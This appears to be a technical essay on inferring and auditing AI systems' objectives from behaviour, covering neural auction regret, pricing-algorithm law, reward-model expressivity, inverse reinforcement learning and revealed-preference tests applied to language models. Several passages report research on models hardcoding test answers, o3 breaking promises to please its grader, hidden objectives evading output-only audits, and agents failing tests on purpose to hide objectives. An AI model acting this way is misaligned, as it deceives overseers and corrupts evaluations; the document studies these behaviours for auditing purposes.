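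### When the auction itself is a neural network

Some recent auctions use a neural network to decide who wins and what they pay. Designers train the network to earn high revenue while giving bidders little reason to misreport their valuations. They measure this incentive as regret, the most that a bidder could gain by misreporting, averaged over the bidders. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited CITransNet, a research model of this kind that can sell several items at once.

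With five items, a bidder's report is five numbers between 0 and 1, so the auditor cannot try every report. Kong and colleagues searched for profitable reports from 20 starting points, improving each in 200 small steps, and repeated the search three times. Because the search can miss the most profitable report, it gives only a lower bound on the true regret. Pessimistic regret can overstate the true regret, so a low value can clear a seller, but a high value may only reflect missing data.

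The researchers also changed the strength of individual features inside the network. Doubling one associated with bidders' profits raised the average regret they found by 0.033. This suggests which part of the network to examine, but the true regret may have changed by a different amount, because the searches before and after the doubling could both have missed reports that would have earned bidders more.

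### The law on algorithmic pricing

US courts have generally required evidence of an agreement between sellers, so prices above the competitive level are not illegal in themselves. A regret audit could detect such prices without evidence of an agreement, but using it to punish sellers would probably require a new rule. Current enforcement concentrates on shared data and software. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential information and align rents. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting the same year. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and a federal court allowed a group of states to proceed against RealPage and three landlords. A Maryland ban was in force by October and 24 states were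 considering further measures, according to The Business Index's *Why 24 US States Want to Ban the Algorithms Setting Your Prices* (2026). Terziev and Gulker object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* (2026) that vague and fragmented legislation leaves companies unsure what is legal. The Federal Trade Commission is separately examining whether companies such as Delta and Uber use personal data to set individual prices, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*.

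## Where a linear model of preferences fails

The main unknown was the value of a click in the bidding audit and the cost of a sale in the pricing audit, and profit is linear in each by definition. For a system whose objective could be almost anything, linearity is an assumption, and the term can refer to two different claims.

### Two kinds of linearity

The weaker claim is that value is linear in visit frequencies, as in the linear program for decisions over time. It holds for any reward that depends only on the current state and action and adds up over steps. The stronger claim is that the reward is itself a weighted sum of a short list of features:

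$$r(s,a)=w_1\phi_1(s,a)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s,a).$$

Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 for a parcel that arrives on time and undamaged, and 0 for any other parcel. The two features are whether the parcel was on time and whether it was undamaged. No weights on these features reproduce the reward. A late, undamaged parcel earns 0, so the weight on "undamaged" must be zero. The weight on "on time" must be zero for the same reason, but then a parcel that is both on time and undamaged would earn 0 instead of 1. The weaker claim still holds, because the robot's value is the share of parcels that arrive on time and undamaged.

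Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few chosen features because this leaves far fewer values to estimate. With 100 states and ten actions, a reward table has 1,000 entries, but five features need only five weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for systems that also gain something from varying their actions, this restriction can identify the reward exactly, provided that no combination of features amounts to a potential-based shaping term, a safety cost or a mixture of the two. The two-state example has three rewards and two potentials, so it allows only one feature. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, and if it is not, the auditor may get a single, precise answer that is wrong.

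### Does the system maximise anything?

A system trained with a reward does not necessarily pursue that reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but training has never strengthened a tendency to seek the button, so the robot has no particular reason to press it. Turner calls a system a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

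Training does select systems with high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a system earns a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue it. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but they assume the system explores far more than any real system would.

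The essay covers only policy gradient methods, and Turner had not yet analysed language models that train on text before reinforcement learning begins. This gap matters because such a model has already learned what rewards and graders are, so reasoning about them can occur early in training and become stronger. A network trained with policy gradients might also learn to plan, and its plans could aim at reward.

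Since late 2024 researchers have published many cases of reasoning models exploiting flaws in their tests, for example by hardcoding the expected answers. These cases don't establish that the models seek reward, since a model may try to pass the tests without caring about it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

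| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In 14 other coding tests, the late versions also followed the grader's preferences on matters such as coding style more than the early versions did. Their sensitivity to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. A separate model trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The researchers changed the models' beliefs through training because a model told about a grader in its prompt may recognise a test and choose whatever the testers seem to want.

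These results are strong evidence that behaviour can depend on beliefs about the grader, but they do not show that the late o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Højmark and colleagues include models that please the grader only to protect some other goal. OpenAI notes that training versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what graders want, but that a model can also act on such beliefs without mentioning them. A researcher who examined o3's reasoning commented under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* that the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* notes that a model might instead want each individual action to be reinforced, or want to be deployed regardless of reward. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that some behaviour of Anthropic's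 Opus looks like obeying an overpowering urge rather than pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user.

A linear program will usually find weights even for a system that has no goal. Suppose the delivery system just sends three standard parcels for every two express ones until it runs out of van space or sorting time. It ends up sending 600 standard and 400 express parcels, and the auditor concludes that it values an express parcel one to three times as much as a standard one.

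The auditor can test this conclusion by changing the available sorting time. If it rises from 1,800 units to 2,400, the rule gives the same plan, but only van space now limits it, so the two kinds of parcel must have equal value. If sorting time falls to 1,400 units, the system sends about 467 standard and 311 express parcels and leaves some van space unused, which is optimal only if an express parcel is worth exactly three times a standard one. Together, the two tests rule out every linear objective except one that is indifferent between all plans.

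The inferred weights can predict behaviour without describing a motive, provided they still fit when conditions change. A good fit to graded behaviour is not enough for an auditor who wants to know what the system would do if nobody were grading it.

### When value does not add up over steps

A purchasing system places one order in the morning and one in the evening, each with supplier 1 or supplier 2, and its operator wants it to use both suppliers every day. Let $V_{12}$ be the value of ordering from supplier 1 in the morning and supplier 2 in the evening, and define $V_{11}$, $V_{21}$ and $V_{22}$ in the same way. If each order has its own reward and the rewards add up, then

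$$V_{12}+V_{21}=V_{11}+V_{22}.$$

If the two acceptable plans are both optimal, the other two must be optimal as well, because they have the same average value and neither can be worth more. So no reward makes the acceptable plans the only optimal ones.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the current step and not on the earlier history, can express certain tasks. They prove this for several ways of describing a task. A simple example is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

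They also give a linear program that determines whether a suitable reward exists. It compares the visit frequencies $d_g$ of each acceptable policy $g$ with the frequencies $d_f$ of every other policy $f$ that differs from an acceptable one in a single action. With $g_0$ as any one of the acceptable policies, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise}\quad & m\\ \text{subject to}\quad & r^Td_g=r^Td_{g_0}\quad\text{for every acceptable }g,\\ & r^Td_f+m\le r^Td_{g_0}\quad\text{for every such }f.\end{aligned}$$

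The rewards need limits, such as −1 and 1, because otherwise the margin $m$ could grow indefinitely. If the maximum margin is positive, the solution includes a reward that expresses the task, but if it is zero, no such reward exists. For the purchasing system, adding the constraints for the two unacceptable plans gives $2m\le 0$, so no reward expresses the task.

Sometimes it helps to allow the acceptable policies to differ slightly in value. Suppose the operator only wants to avoid using supplier 2 twice in a day. No reward makes the other three plans equal in value and better than using supplier 2 twice. But a reward of 1 for each order from supplier 1 gives the three acceptable plans values of 2, 1 and 1, ignoring discounting, and the unacceptable plan a value of 0. Allowing these differences does not help when the system must use both suppliers, because the acceptable and unacceptable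 plans then have the same average value under any reward.

Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more different.

An auditor may not notice the problem, because any single fixed policy is optimal under some reward. If the purchasing system tosses a coin each morning to decide which supplier to use first, it has the same visit frequencies as a system that tosses a separate coin for every order. An auditor using the linear program would therefore conclude that both systems are indifferent between all four plans. But the first system never uses the same supplier twice in a day, while the second does so half the time.

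The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the state. If the evening state includes the morning's supplier, a reward of 1 for choosing the other supplier expresses the task exactly. This takes a lot of computation when a long history matters. Remembering the last 20 orders, each from one of two suppliers, multiplies the number of states by about a million.

Attitudes to risk cause the same difficulty. A cautious system may choose a certain reward of 5 over a 50% chance of 11. An auditor who compares average rewards will find a regret of 0.5, although the system may have made no mistake by its own standards. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their totals can differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant.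 So no Markov reward can have a total equal to, for example, the square root of the money earned. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on what the system has already earned, which a Markov reward cannot take into account.

The auditor can again add the missing information, here the running total, to the state. With totals from 0 to 10,000 in whole dollars, 100 states become about a million. If all the rewards arrive at the end, the auditor only needs to replace each final amount with its value to the system, but Skalse and Abate point out that a reward built this way for one environment may not produce the same behaviour in another.

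They identify a similar problem with instructions about what must remain possible, such as "always be able to return to the start". For each environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly, but usually no single reward does so in every environment. A warehouse robot that follows this instruction might avoid two doors that open only one way. The auditor would infer a penalty for using those doors and wrongly expect the robot to avoid similar doors that open both ways in a second warehouse. Testing the robot in both warehouses would reveal the mistake.

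### Trade-offs without fixed prices

Even if rewards add up over steps, a system may not trade its features against each other at fixed rates. Suppose an assistant can give one of three answers, whose scores for accuracy and clarity are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). An assistant that maximises the lower of the two scores chooses the third answer. With non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that are not both zero, the third answer has a weighted score of $0.4(w_1+w_2)$. The better of the other two scores at least $0.5(w_1+w_2)$, so no such weights explain the choice. The third answer is called unsupported because it lies below the line that joins the other two.

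If the auditor allows negative weights, the linear program does find an explanation. Weights of −1 and −1 give the answers values of −1, −1 and −0.8, so the third is best. The auditor would conclude that the assistant dislikes both accuracy and clarity. The auditor can test this by adding an answer that scores (0, 0). An assistant with the negative weights would choose it, but one that maximises the lower of the two scores would stay with (0.4, 0.4).

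Tossing a coin between the first two answers would average 0.5 on both scores. An assistant that ranked options by their average scores would therefore prefer the coin toss to the third answer, which scores (0.4, 0.4). Choosing the third answer makes sense only if the assistant requires each individual answer to be acceptable on both scores. A linear program that allows coin tosses cannot represent this requirement, because it uses only averages.

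Thresholds can be harder to detect because the fitted weights may look reasonable. For example, a support system might close as many cases as it can while keeping customer satisfaction at 0.8 or above.

| Option | Satisfaction | Share of cases closed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B, chosen | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| D, offered later | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The choice of B over A and C fits any weight on satisfaction between two and three times the weight on closed cases. With any of these weights, a linear model predicts that the system will switch to D, since closing far more cases outweighs a loss of 0.01 in satisfaction. But the system stays with B because D is below the threshold.

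Strict priorities look like very large weights. If a system gives up 0.8 of its revenue score to gain 0.01 in safety, its weight on safety must be at least 80 times its weight on revenue. The auditor cannot tell from this choice whether the ratio is 80 or whether the system would give up any amount of revenue for the smallest gain in safety. On a finite list of options, a large enough weight always reproduces a strict priority. If averages of those options are also allowed, differences in safety can be arbitrarily small, so no finite weight is large enough.

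Skalse and Abate prove that, for a system with several rewards, a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies only if the ranking corresponds to fixed weights on the separate rewards. Maximising the worst score, meeting thresholds and following strict priorities don't satisfy this condition, except in special cases such as when one reward is always the lowest. The theorem requires the single reward to rank every pair of policies correctly, so fixed weights may still explain a single choice, as they did for B.

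### Features that nobody measured

The weights can also fit perfectly when the relevant feature is missing. Suppose an assistant always prefers the longer of two answers, and the auditor records only accuracy, the share of each answer's claims that are correct.

| Comparison | Chosen answer | Declined answer |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% accurate, 400 words | 60% accurate, 150 words |
| Second | 80% accurate, 300 words | 50% accurate, 100 words |
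| Third | 70% accurate, 250 words | 40% accurate, 120 words |
| Fourth | 50% accurate, 500 words | 90% accurate, 100 words |

Any positive weight on accuracy explains the first three choices with zero regret. An auditor who stopped there would have a perfect fit but confidently predict the wrong choice in the fourth comparison. If the auditor also records length, the first three choices are consistent with accuracy alone, length alone and every positive combination of the two. The fourth choice then implies that the assistant values 100 extra words at least as much as ten percentage points of accuracy.

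Højmark and colleagues cite two real examples. A game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was. A system meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. For language models, the missing feature may be the grader's approval, which is perfectly correlated with the intended behaviour whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

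To separate perfectly correlated features, the auditor has to create cases in which they differ, like the fourth comparison. This requires some idea of what the missing feature might be. Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a model, and according to Anthropic, a replica of that model withstood testing that relied only on its outputs. An auditor whose features did not include the reward model's biases might mistakenly conclude that such a model was maximising the quality of its answers.

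### Constraints that nobody recorded

Suppose the delivery firm has agreed with a partner to send at most 300 express parcels a day, and the auditor does not know this. The system sends 700 standard and 300 express parcels and earns 2,300 dollars, the most it can earn under the agreement. The auditor sees full vans, spare sorting time and a shortfall of 100 dollars. The only linear objectives that explain this plan give equal weight to the two kinds of parcel, so the system appears to value an express parcel at a dollar less than its profit.

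Once the linear program includes the limit on express parcels, there is no longer a reason to suspect that the system dislikes them. Charges of 2 dollars for each place in the vans and 1 dollar for each express parcel exactly cover the profit on both kinds of parcel, so total profit cannot exceed $2\times 1{,}000+1\times 300=2{,}300$ dollars. The apparent dislike was the dual multiplier on the limit, which was missing from the earlier program.

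Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this relationship for systems that gain something from varying their actions. A constrained system then behaves exactly like an unconstrained one whose reward is $r-\Psi\xi$, where $\Psi$ contains the costs that the constraints limit and $\xi$ contains the multipliers. Without that gain, other behaviour may also be optimal for the changed reward. In the delivery example, if both kinds of parcel are worth 2 dollars, every plan that fills the vans within the sorting-time limit is optimal.

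In one example, a system has two actions, and the second is worth 2 more than the first. The system also gains from varying its actions, so without a constraint it would choose the second 88% of the time. A constraint limits this to 75%. An auditor who doesn't know about the limit would infer that the second action is worth only about 1.1 more, while one who does can infer only that the difference is at least that much, which is less precise but includes the true value.

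If the limit disappears, the two explanations lead to different predictions. The delivery system would return to 400 express parcels if a contract had held it back, but would have no reason to if it valued both kinds equally. When the auditor cannot remove a suspected constraint, they need independent evidence, such as the contract itself. Accepting the developer's word would be unwise, because although overlooking a constraint can wrongly suggest a hidden objective, a made-up constraint can conceal one. In the extreme case, if the constraints allow only the observed plan, that plan is optimal for every objective.

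### How objectives produce behaviour

To infer an objective from behaviour, the auditor needs a model of how the objective leads to the behaviour. The linear programs assume that the system maximises its objective, exactly or to within a tolerance. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without such a model. They separate an agent into a reward and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. Their work concerns human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

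Without restrictions on the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner may ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. Three simple pairs always fit:

- a planner that ignores its reward, together with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, together with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else;
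- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, together with the negative of the second reward.

Observing the agent in more environments narrows the feasible reward set when the auditor can assume optimal behaviour, but it may not help without that assumption. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A program that describes one pair needs only a small addition to reverse the signs of both, so describing a system as competently pursuing profit is about as simple as describing it as having losses as its goal and competently avoiding them. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the three simple pairs are likely to be simpler than a realistic account of human preferences, which would have to describe many biases in detail.

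They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People do make such assumptions, since they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. For an AI system, the auditor may also be able to read the code, examine the training process or measure the system's abilities separately. This makes it easy in practice to dismiss a planner that systematically acts against its own preferences, but the reason for dismissing it does not come from the log of choices.

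*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines how much harm a slightly wrong behavioural model does, comparing the three most common models. The first assumes that the agent is optimal. The Boltzmann model assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards and $\beta$ controls how strongly it prefers better actions. The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions. A model is robust to a particular error if the inferred reward still has the same optimal policies as the true reward or, on a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

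The exact optimality model is not robust to any error. The Boltzmann model still gives the right optimal policies for any agent that takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong value of $\beta$, and the entropy model only to a wrong weight on its bonus.

Suppose a system chooses one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. An auditor who assumes exact optimality has to conclude that the two are equally good, since the system uses both. The Boltzmann model implies that the frequent action is better by $\ln 9/\beta\approx 2.2/\beta$. If the system actually chooses the better action 90% of the time however small the difference is, then this estimate doesn't measure the size of the difference, but the auditor still knows which action is better.

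None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. In the two-state example, a system with a discount factor of 0.2 stays even though each step in the second state is worth 3 to it. An auditor who assumes a discount factor of 0.5 and knows the other two rewards will infer that such a step is worth at most 2. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) points out that researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to find out afterwards which value an agent used. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features does not make the models much more robust.

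These theorems require exactly the same optimal policies or ranking, so they may make small errors look worse than they are. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore determines how far behaviour can depart from a model before the error in the reward exceeds a chosen threshold. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) explains that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate behavioural model gives a mostly accurate reward, but may be practically insurmountable if slight errors in the model can lead to large errors in the reward.

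The auditor may also be wrong about what the system knew when it acted. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) describes a manager who can invest in a project in two stages, each costing 1. Completing the project returns 4 if conditions turn out well and nothing otherwise. Investing once and then pulling out loses 1, which looks worse than never investing, but the manager may have received good news before the first stage and bad news before the second. A single case of pulling out therefore doesn't prove a mistake, though a high rate of pulling out can. Each manager who pulls out loses 1 and each one who continues gains at most 2, so if more than two thirds pull out, managers would have done better on average by not investing. An auditor could apply the same test to an AI agent that often starts purchases and then cancels them.

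### Remedies, and what they cost

The remedies for these failures all let the auditor consider more objectives, so more objectives fit the same behaviour.

Adding a feature, whether a property of the outcome or a piece of history, never rules out an objective, because the auditor can always give the new feature a weight of zero. When the assistant's auditor added length, every positive weight on accuracy still explained the first three comparisons, and so did many objectives that valued length. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) proves that several rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the purchasing system, one reward could count orders from supplier 1 and another orders from supplier 2, with at least one order from each required every day. No single Markov reward can express this task,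 but an auditor who accepts any number of rewards could explain almost any set of policies.

A piecewise-linear objective can represent fixed prices that change at certain points. The lower of two scores, for instance, is the largest $t$ that satisfies $t\le x_1$ and $t\le x_2$, so maximising it over a set with linear constraints is still a linear program. If coin tosses are feasible, the LP bound for the three answers is 0.5, although the best single answer achieves only 0.4. Ordinary linear objectives are included as those with a single piece. The extra freedom is considerable. Suppose the observed option has positive scores $z_1$ and $z_2$, and consider the objective

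$$\min\left(\frac{x_1}{z_1},\frac{x_2}{z_2}\right).$$

The observed option has a value of 1, and another option can exceed that only if it is better on both scores. Every option that no alternative beats on both scores is therefore optimal for some objective of this form. In the support example, an auditor who allowed such objectives could have explained a choice of A, B or C. Only choices from several different sets of options can contradict all such objectives, and Afriat's test in revealed preference theory is designed to find these contradictions.

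Allowing for risk aversion has a similar effect. De Oliveira and Lamba prove that the more risk averse an agent is, the more sequences of actions an observer can explain as rational. An auditor who does not know how risk averse a system is must therefore accept every sequence that would be rational for the most risk-averse system they consider plausible.

Allowing for small errors can make a linear model appear to fit an assistant whose objective is not linear. Take the answers (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) again, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The third answer has a regret of $\max(w_1,w_2)-0.4$, which is at least 0.1. With a tolerance of exactly 0.1, only equal weights fit. The auditor would conclude that the assistant values accuracy and clarity equally and makes small mistakes, although it has maximised the lower of the two scores without error. A tolerance of 0.2 admits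 every weight on accuracy between 0.4 and 0.6. At a tolerance of 0.6 all the weights fit, so the choice provides no information about them.

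## Preference tests without a linear objective, and their results on language models

A linear objective gives each feature a fixed value, so an auditor who relies on one will misjudge a system whose trade-offs change with circumstances. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat found a test that needs no fixed values. It checks whether a single ranking of the goods on offer would explain everything an agent buys with a budget as prices change. The test is still a linear program, but its unknowns are the values of whole purchases, not of features.

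### Afriat's theorem

Suppose an AI agent buys coffee and tea for an office. On occasion $t$ the prices are $p_t$, and the agent spends its whole budget on the bundle $x_t$, which lists the number of packs of each. The auditor assumes only that the agent's objective, which economists call a utility function, always increases with more coffee or tea. The objective does not have to be a weighted sum of the packs.

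Afriat's theorem states that some utility function of this kind explains every purchase exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t>0$ such that

$$u_s-u_t\;\le\;\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and }t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion $t$, $\lambda_t$ is the value of an extra dollar on that occasion, and $p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)$ is how much more bundle $s$ would have cost. If bundle $s$ would have been cheaper than the actual purchase, the right-hand side is negative, so bundle $s$ must have a lower utility. If its utility were at least as high, the agent could have done better by buying it and spending the leftover money on more.

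According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), the program has $2N$ unknowns and $N^2$ inequalities for $N$ purchases, so 100 purchases require 200 unknowns and 10,000 inequalities. A linear program cannot impose the strict condition $\lambda_t>0$, but the auditor can require $\lambda_t\ge 1$ instead, because multiplying all the unknowns by the same positive number preserves the inequalities.

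Any solution also provides a utility function that explains the purchases:

$$U(x)=\min_t\,\bigl\{u_t+\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x-x_t)\bigr\}.$$

For example, suppose the agent buys 1 pack of coffee and 4 of tea when coffee costs 2 dollars and tea 1 dollar. When the prices are reversed, it buys 4 packs of coffee and 1 of tea. It spends 6 dollars each time. No linear objective explains this unless both drinks are worthless. Because the agent bought some of each, the first purchase requires coffee to be worth exactly twice as much as tea, and the second requires the opposite. Afriat's inequalities do have a solution, with both utilities equal to 0 and both multipliers equal to 1. With $x$ packs of coffee and $y$ of tea, the utility function is

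$$U(x,y)=\min(2x+y,\;x+2y)-6,$$

under which an extra pack of either drink is worth less when the office already has plenty of it.

Many other functions fit too. With both multipliers at 1, either bundle could be better than the other by up to 3, so these purchases do not show which one the agent prefers. Krishnamurthy also notes that if any utility function explains a finite set of purchases, so does a continuous, concave and increasing one. So no number of purchases can reveal a sudden jump in the agent's utility, such as a threshold.

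### Purchases that contradict each other

Now suppose the agent buys (4, 1), meaning 4 packs of coffee and 1 of tea, when coffee costs 2 dollars and tea 1 dollar. When the prices are reversed, it buys (1, 4). It spends 9 dollars each time, although the other bundle would have cost only 6. The inequalities become

$$u_2-u_1\le-3\lambda_1,\qquad u_1-u_2\le-3\lambda_2.$$

Adding them gives $0\le-3(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible because both multipliers are positive. This sum is a certificate like those for LP bounds.

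The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) expresses the same requirement without utilities. One bundle is directly revealed preferred to another if the agent bought it when the other cost no more. It is revealed preferred if a chain of such comparisons connects the two. GARP forbids the agent from buying a bundle when another bundle revealed preferred to it costs less. A set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when Afriat's inequalities have a solution, and software can check GARP in time proportional to $N^3$.

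With three goods, purchases can break GARP even though no two of them contradict each other. For example, an agent might buy one pack a day for 2 dollars. On Monday it buys coffee when tea costs 1 dollar and milk 3. On Tuesday it buys tea when milk costs 1 dollar and coffee 3. On Wednesday it buys milk when coffee costs 1 dollar and tea 3. Coffee is revealed preferred to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee.

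### The efficiency index

Few agents are perfectly consistent, so economists also measure how serious the contradictions are. To compute Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), we count a comparison only if the declined bundle would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which no contradiction remains. In the example with (4, 1) and (1, 4), each declined bundle would have cost 6 of the 9 dollars, so the comparisons count only if $9e\ge 6$. The index is therefore 2/3, which means the agent's choices fit some utility function if we allow it to waste up to a third of its budget.

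Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that the index can miss a contradiction completely. Suppose the agent buys (4, 1) when each drink costs 1 dollar, so (1, 4) would have cost the same. Later it buys (1, 4) for 9 dollars when (4, 1) would have cost 6. These choices violate GARP, but the first comparison no longer counts for any $e$ below 1, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties almost never arise if the tester draws the prices independently at random from a continuous range and the agent spends its whole budget each time.

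Other measures calculate how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In the original example, a trader could buy each bundle for 6 dollars at the prices where the agent declined it and sell it to the agent for 9 dollars at the other prices, making 6 dollars in total from 18 dollars of sales. These measures are positive whenever purchases break GARP, but they can jump when a purchase changes slightly, which makes them less convenient for training.

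### Power, and what passing means

A system may pass the test because the test was easy. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a particular kind of failure, and economists often calculate how frequently random purchases would break GARP. Suppose the agent has 9 dollars at each of the two sets of prices and spends a random share on coffee. Its purchases contradict each other only if, both times, it spends more than two thirds of the budget on the more expensive drink. This has probability $1/3\times 1/3=1/9$, so an agent that chooses at random would pass 89% of the time.

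With ten purchases at each set of prices, the probability of detecting random choice rises to

$$\left(1-\left(\tfrac23\right)^{10}\right)^2\approx 97\%.$$

More data would not help if the prices never changed. When only the budget varies, a purchase from a larger budget never costs less than one from a smaller budget, so every agent passes. The auditor should therefore calculate the test's power in advance and choose prices that make contradictions possible.

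Passing a preference test shows only that some utility function fits the purchases, so a test with high power against random choice can still miss a hidden objective. If a vendor pays a commission on coffee and the agent ranks bundles by a mixture of the office's needs and the commission, the agent is still maximising an increasing utility function and will pass every such test. A simple program that always spends half the budget on each drink will also pass, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities.

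A system could also fail the test on purpose. Krishnamurthy's main application is detecting whether an adversary's radar is adapting its signals to some objective, and he also considers how a radar might hide its objective by deliberately acting suboptimally. An agent that recognised the test could likewise make a few contradictory purchases to look as if it had no objective.

### Budget experiments

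In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 divide budgets in tasks covering risk, payments at different times, sharing money with others, and food. The model's average efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than that of people in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets. Andrews accepts that the test was powerful enough for its purpose but argues that more goods and budgets would make it more demanding.

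Longer tests can be much harder to pass. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) use data from an earlier experiment in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. These figures do not show that GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people, because three goods and 50 choices create many more opportunities for contradiction.

Aguiar and Kashaev tested a time-series forecasting model, Amazon's Chronos-2, rather than a language model. They trained it on purchases by 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP, then used it to predict what the real people would choose. The training reduced the error in predicting their next choice by 31%, and the error over the next 5 to 15 choices by 17% to 18%, even though nearly all of them violated GARP.

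For a language model, the auditor also has to decide which choices belong to the same agent. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as managing a household's grocery budget, and comparing only the choices it makes in that role. But roles can reduce consistency. Andrews cites an experiment in which telling a model to act as, for example, a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially lowered its compliance with GARP. Andrews would also count it as a contradiction if the model chose differently when the same problem was reworded.

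Andrews runs no tests on language models but proposes that developers measure consistency regularly and suggests they could penalise inconsistency during training. The penalty needs no human labels, because contradictions can be detected from the model's choices alone. Aguiar and Kashaev object that it might disrupt training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and that the efficiency index is very sensitive to the design of the test. Another concern for auditors is that the penalty could make a model with a hidden objective pursue that objective more consistently. Andrews acknowledges that coherent choices can serve a terrible objective and does not suggest using the penalty alone.

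### Choices between investments

The most detailed recent results come from Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. In June 2026 they gave twelve models a choice between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation (a measure of risk). The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. Seven had downloadable weights, so the researchers could read the exact probability of each answer. For the other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking repeatedly.

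The paper reports six tests of consistency. All twelve models always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences changed smoothly as the numbers changed. Results on three other tests were more mixed. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
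| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Transitivity means that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Claude 4.5 Haiku violated this in about one case in seven. The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its table includes this lower result.

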